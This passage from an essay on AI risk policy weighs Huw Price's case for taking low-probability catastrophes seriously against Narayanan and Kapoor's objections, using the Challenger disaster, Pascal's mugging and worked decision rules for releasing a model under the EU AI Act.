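The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks today. Price objects that only near certainty that the danger was unreal would have justified dismissing it, and that *Nature* did not have the expertise to be that certain.

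The burden of proof depends on which mistake is worse. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price treats AI risk like a possible heart attack. Narayanan and Kapoor treat restrictions on AI more like a conviction, which the state has to justify. The better comparison depends on what the government is considering, since a ban imposes a far greater burden than a study of the risk.

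A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a disaster with probability p would cost L lives, and a precaution would prevent a share r of the risk at a cost equivalent to C lives. The precaution is worthwhile, on average, if

p × r × L > C, or p > C / (rL).

For human extinction, L is about 8 billion. If a monitoring programme removes a tenth of the risk and costs the equivalent of 8 lives, it is justified when the probability of extinction is above 1 in 100 million. If a long halt to AI development also removes a tenth of the risk but causes 8 million deaths by delaying new medicines, the probability must be above 1%. Price's principle is therefore a strong argument for research and monitoring, but it doesn't by itself justify a halt.

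Price's main example is the night before the Challenger launch. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, and the company at first recommended a delay. After NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle exploded the next day, killing all seven people on board. Price grants that it was clearer in that case who the experts were, because the engineers had designed the part they were worried about. They also identified the conditions in which it would fail, and few warnings about AI takeover are as specific. Hindsight makes the example more persuasive, because people rarely remember warnings that turned out to be wrong.

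Price responds to the objection that AI has no objective probabilities by arguing that it differs from other risks only in degree. Nobody had run large trials on the Challenger either, and risk managers often have to work with imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from experts' judgement. He argues that there is no alternative to using such probabilities when a choice is unavoidable. Narayanan and Kapoor could answthat even if a government has to choose, that doesn't entitle it to choose the most burdensome option.

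Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk. He doesn't specify what unit would replace a flight. If the unit is a year, his bound permits 800 expected deaths a year from human extinction. If the unit is the release of a new model, and companies release a hundred models a year, the bound permits 80,000. Testing alone could hardly show that AI meets this standard, since the rule of three would require 30 million trials without a disaster.

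### Pascal's mugging

A principle of taking small probabilities seriously may give too much power to anyone who can describe a big enough disaster. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens something terrible unless you hand over your wallet. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he can do what he says. If he threatens eight billion people, the expected loss is 0.008 lives, and you may decide to keep your wallet. He then claims that he can kill 10²⁴ people in another universe. At the same probability, the expected loss is now a trillion lives. If you compare only expected harms, you will have to hand over your wallet unless your probability falls as fast as his threats grow.

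Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar danger in arguments that count everyone who might ever live. If extinction is an almost unlimited loss, reducing its probability by any amount seems more important than everything else a government does. The same reasoning can also support opposite policies, because halting AI might, with some tiny probability, prevent an invention that would have saved humanity from an asteroid. A government choosing between these policies would be relying on the ratio of two tiny probabilities, both of which are guesses.

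Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general, and says any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. But he thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". This reply depends on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. The experts' 3% is far from tiny, but the public's median answer fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when FRI changed its questions.

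Price could give a better reply by capping the loss that counts. If a government counts only people alive today, the loss from extinction is at most about 8 billion lives, and a mugger can't raise it. If the probability of extinction is one in a trillion, the expected loss is less than a hundredth of a life, so the government can ignore the threat. If it is 1%, the expected loss is 80 million lives, and cost-benefit reasoning supports large precautions without any appeal to future generations. The dispute is then about whether the evidence supports a probability high enough to justify a specific policy. That is easier to settle than the exact probability, at least for cheap policies that even a very low probability would justify.

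### Three rules for one decision

In the earlier example, a government had to decide whether to release an AI model that would save 2,000 lives but had a 0.001% to 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. Suppose the government can also attach one of two conditions to the release. Mandatory incident reporting would remove 5% of the risk and save ten more lives by exposing ordinary faults. Strong safeguards would remove 90% of the risk but save 100 fewer lives because of the delay. The table shows the expected number of lives saved minus the expected deaths from a disaster.

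| Policy | Disaster risk 0.001% | Disaster risk 0.1% | Disaster risk 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional release | 1,990 | 1,000 | −8,000 |
| Release with incident reporting | about 2,000 | 1,060 | −7,490 |
| Release with safeguards | 1,899 | 1,800 | 900 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A government that weighs expected harm against expected benefit needs a single probability. It should choose reporting if the risk is below about 0.013%, safeguards if it is between 0.013% and 1.9%, and no release if it is higher. This rule takes every cost and benefit into account, but the experts' range includes some probabilities that favour reporting and others that favour safeguards. Gasiola and colleagues also discuss a simpler version that multiplies probability by severity and compares the result with a threshold. They object that it can classify an extreme harm as minimal risk because the harm is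 improbable.

Under a severity-first rule, the regulator first considers the size of the possible harm. A million deaths would surely exceed any cutoff, so strict requirements such as the safeguards would apply by default. The regulator would then estimate the probability, and could relax the requirements if it turned out to be very low. This lets the regulator act before knowing the probability, and keeps the safeguards in place while the evidence is unclear.

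Gasiola and colleagues think the AI Act implicitly works this way, while also weighing benefits against drawbacks. They point out that, with some exceptions, it bans police from using live remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places, whatever the probability of harm. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* likewise treats such systems as a case where severity triggers stricter controls. But scanning a crowd affects people's privacy practically every time, so a rule based on expected harm could lead to the same ban. The Act's treatment of high-risk uses is better evidence for their reading, because it first lists uses that could cause severe harm and only then lets providers argue that a particular system poses no significant risk.

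Putting severity first can overlook harms that are small individually but frequent. Suppose another model gives bad medical advice that kills 3,000 people a year, one at a time. It is expected to kill more people than the first model if the first model's disaster risk is below 0.3%. Whether it meets the severity cutoff again depends on the exposure unit. If the regulator assesses each death separately, the model may fall below the cutoff, but if the regulator assesses a whole year of use, the severity is 3,000 deaths.

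A third approach is to look for policies that do well across the range of estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Incident reporting meets this standard because it saves ten lives even if there is no risk of disaster. The safeguards don't, because without any risk their only effect would be 100 deaths. Yet if the risk is 1%, reporting leaves 9,500 expected deaths and the safeguards leave 1,000. A policy should also be adequate if the risk turns out to be high, which their test doesn't ensure.

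The government could instead compare each policy with the best one at every probability in the range, and choose the policy whose largest shortfall in lives saved is smallest. The largest shortfall is about 100 lives for the safeguards, about 2,000 for no release and 8,390 for reporting, so the government would choose the safeguards. That choice still depends on where the range ends. If the highest credible risk were 10% instead of 1%, the safeguards could fall 8,100 lives short, and the government would choose not to release the model.

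The choice also depends on how well the safeguards work. If they prevented only half of the risk instead of 90%, a 1% risk would still mean 5,000 expected deaths, and refusing the release would be better. Testers can at least measure how often a filter blocks simulated attacks, so the government may learn more from testing the safeguards than from asking experts to estimate the probability of disaster again.
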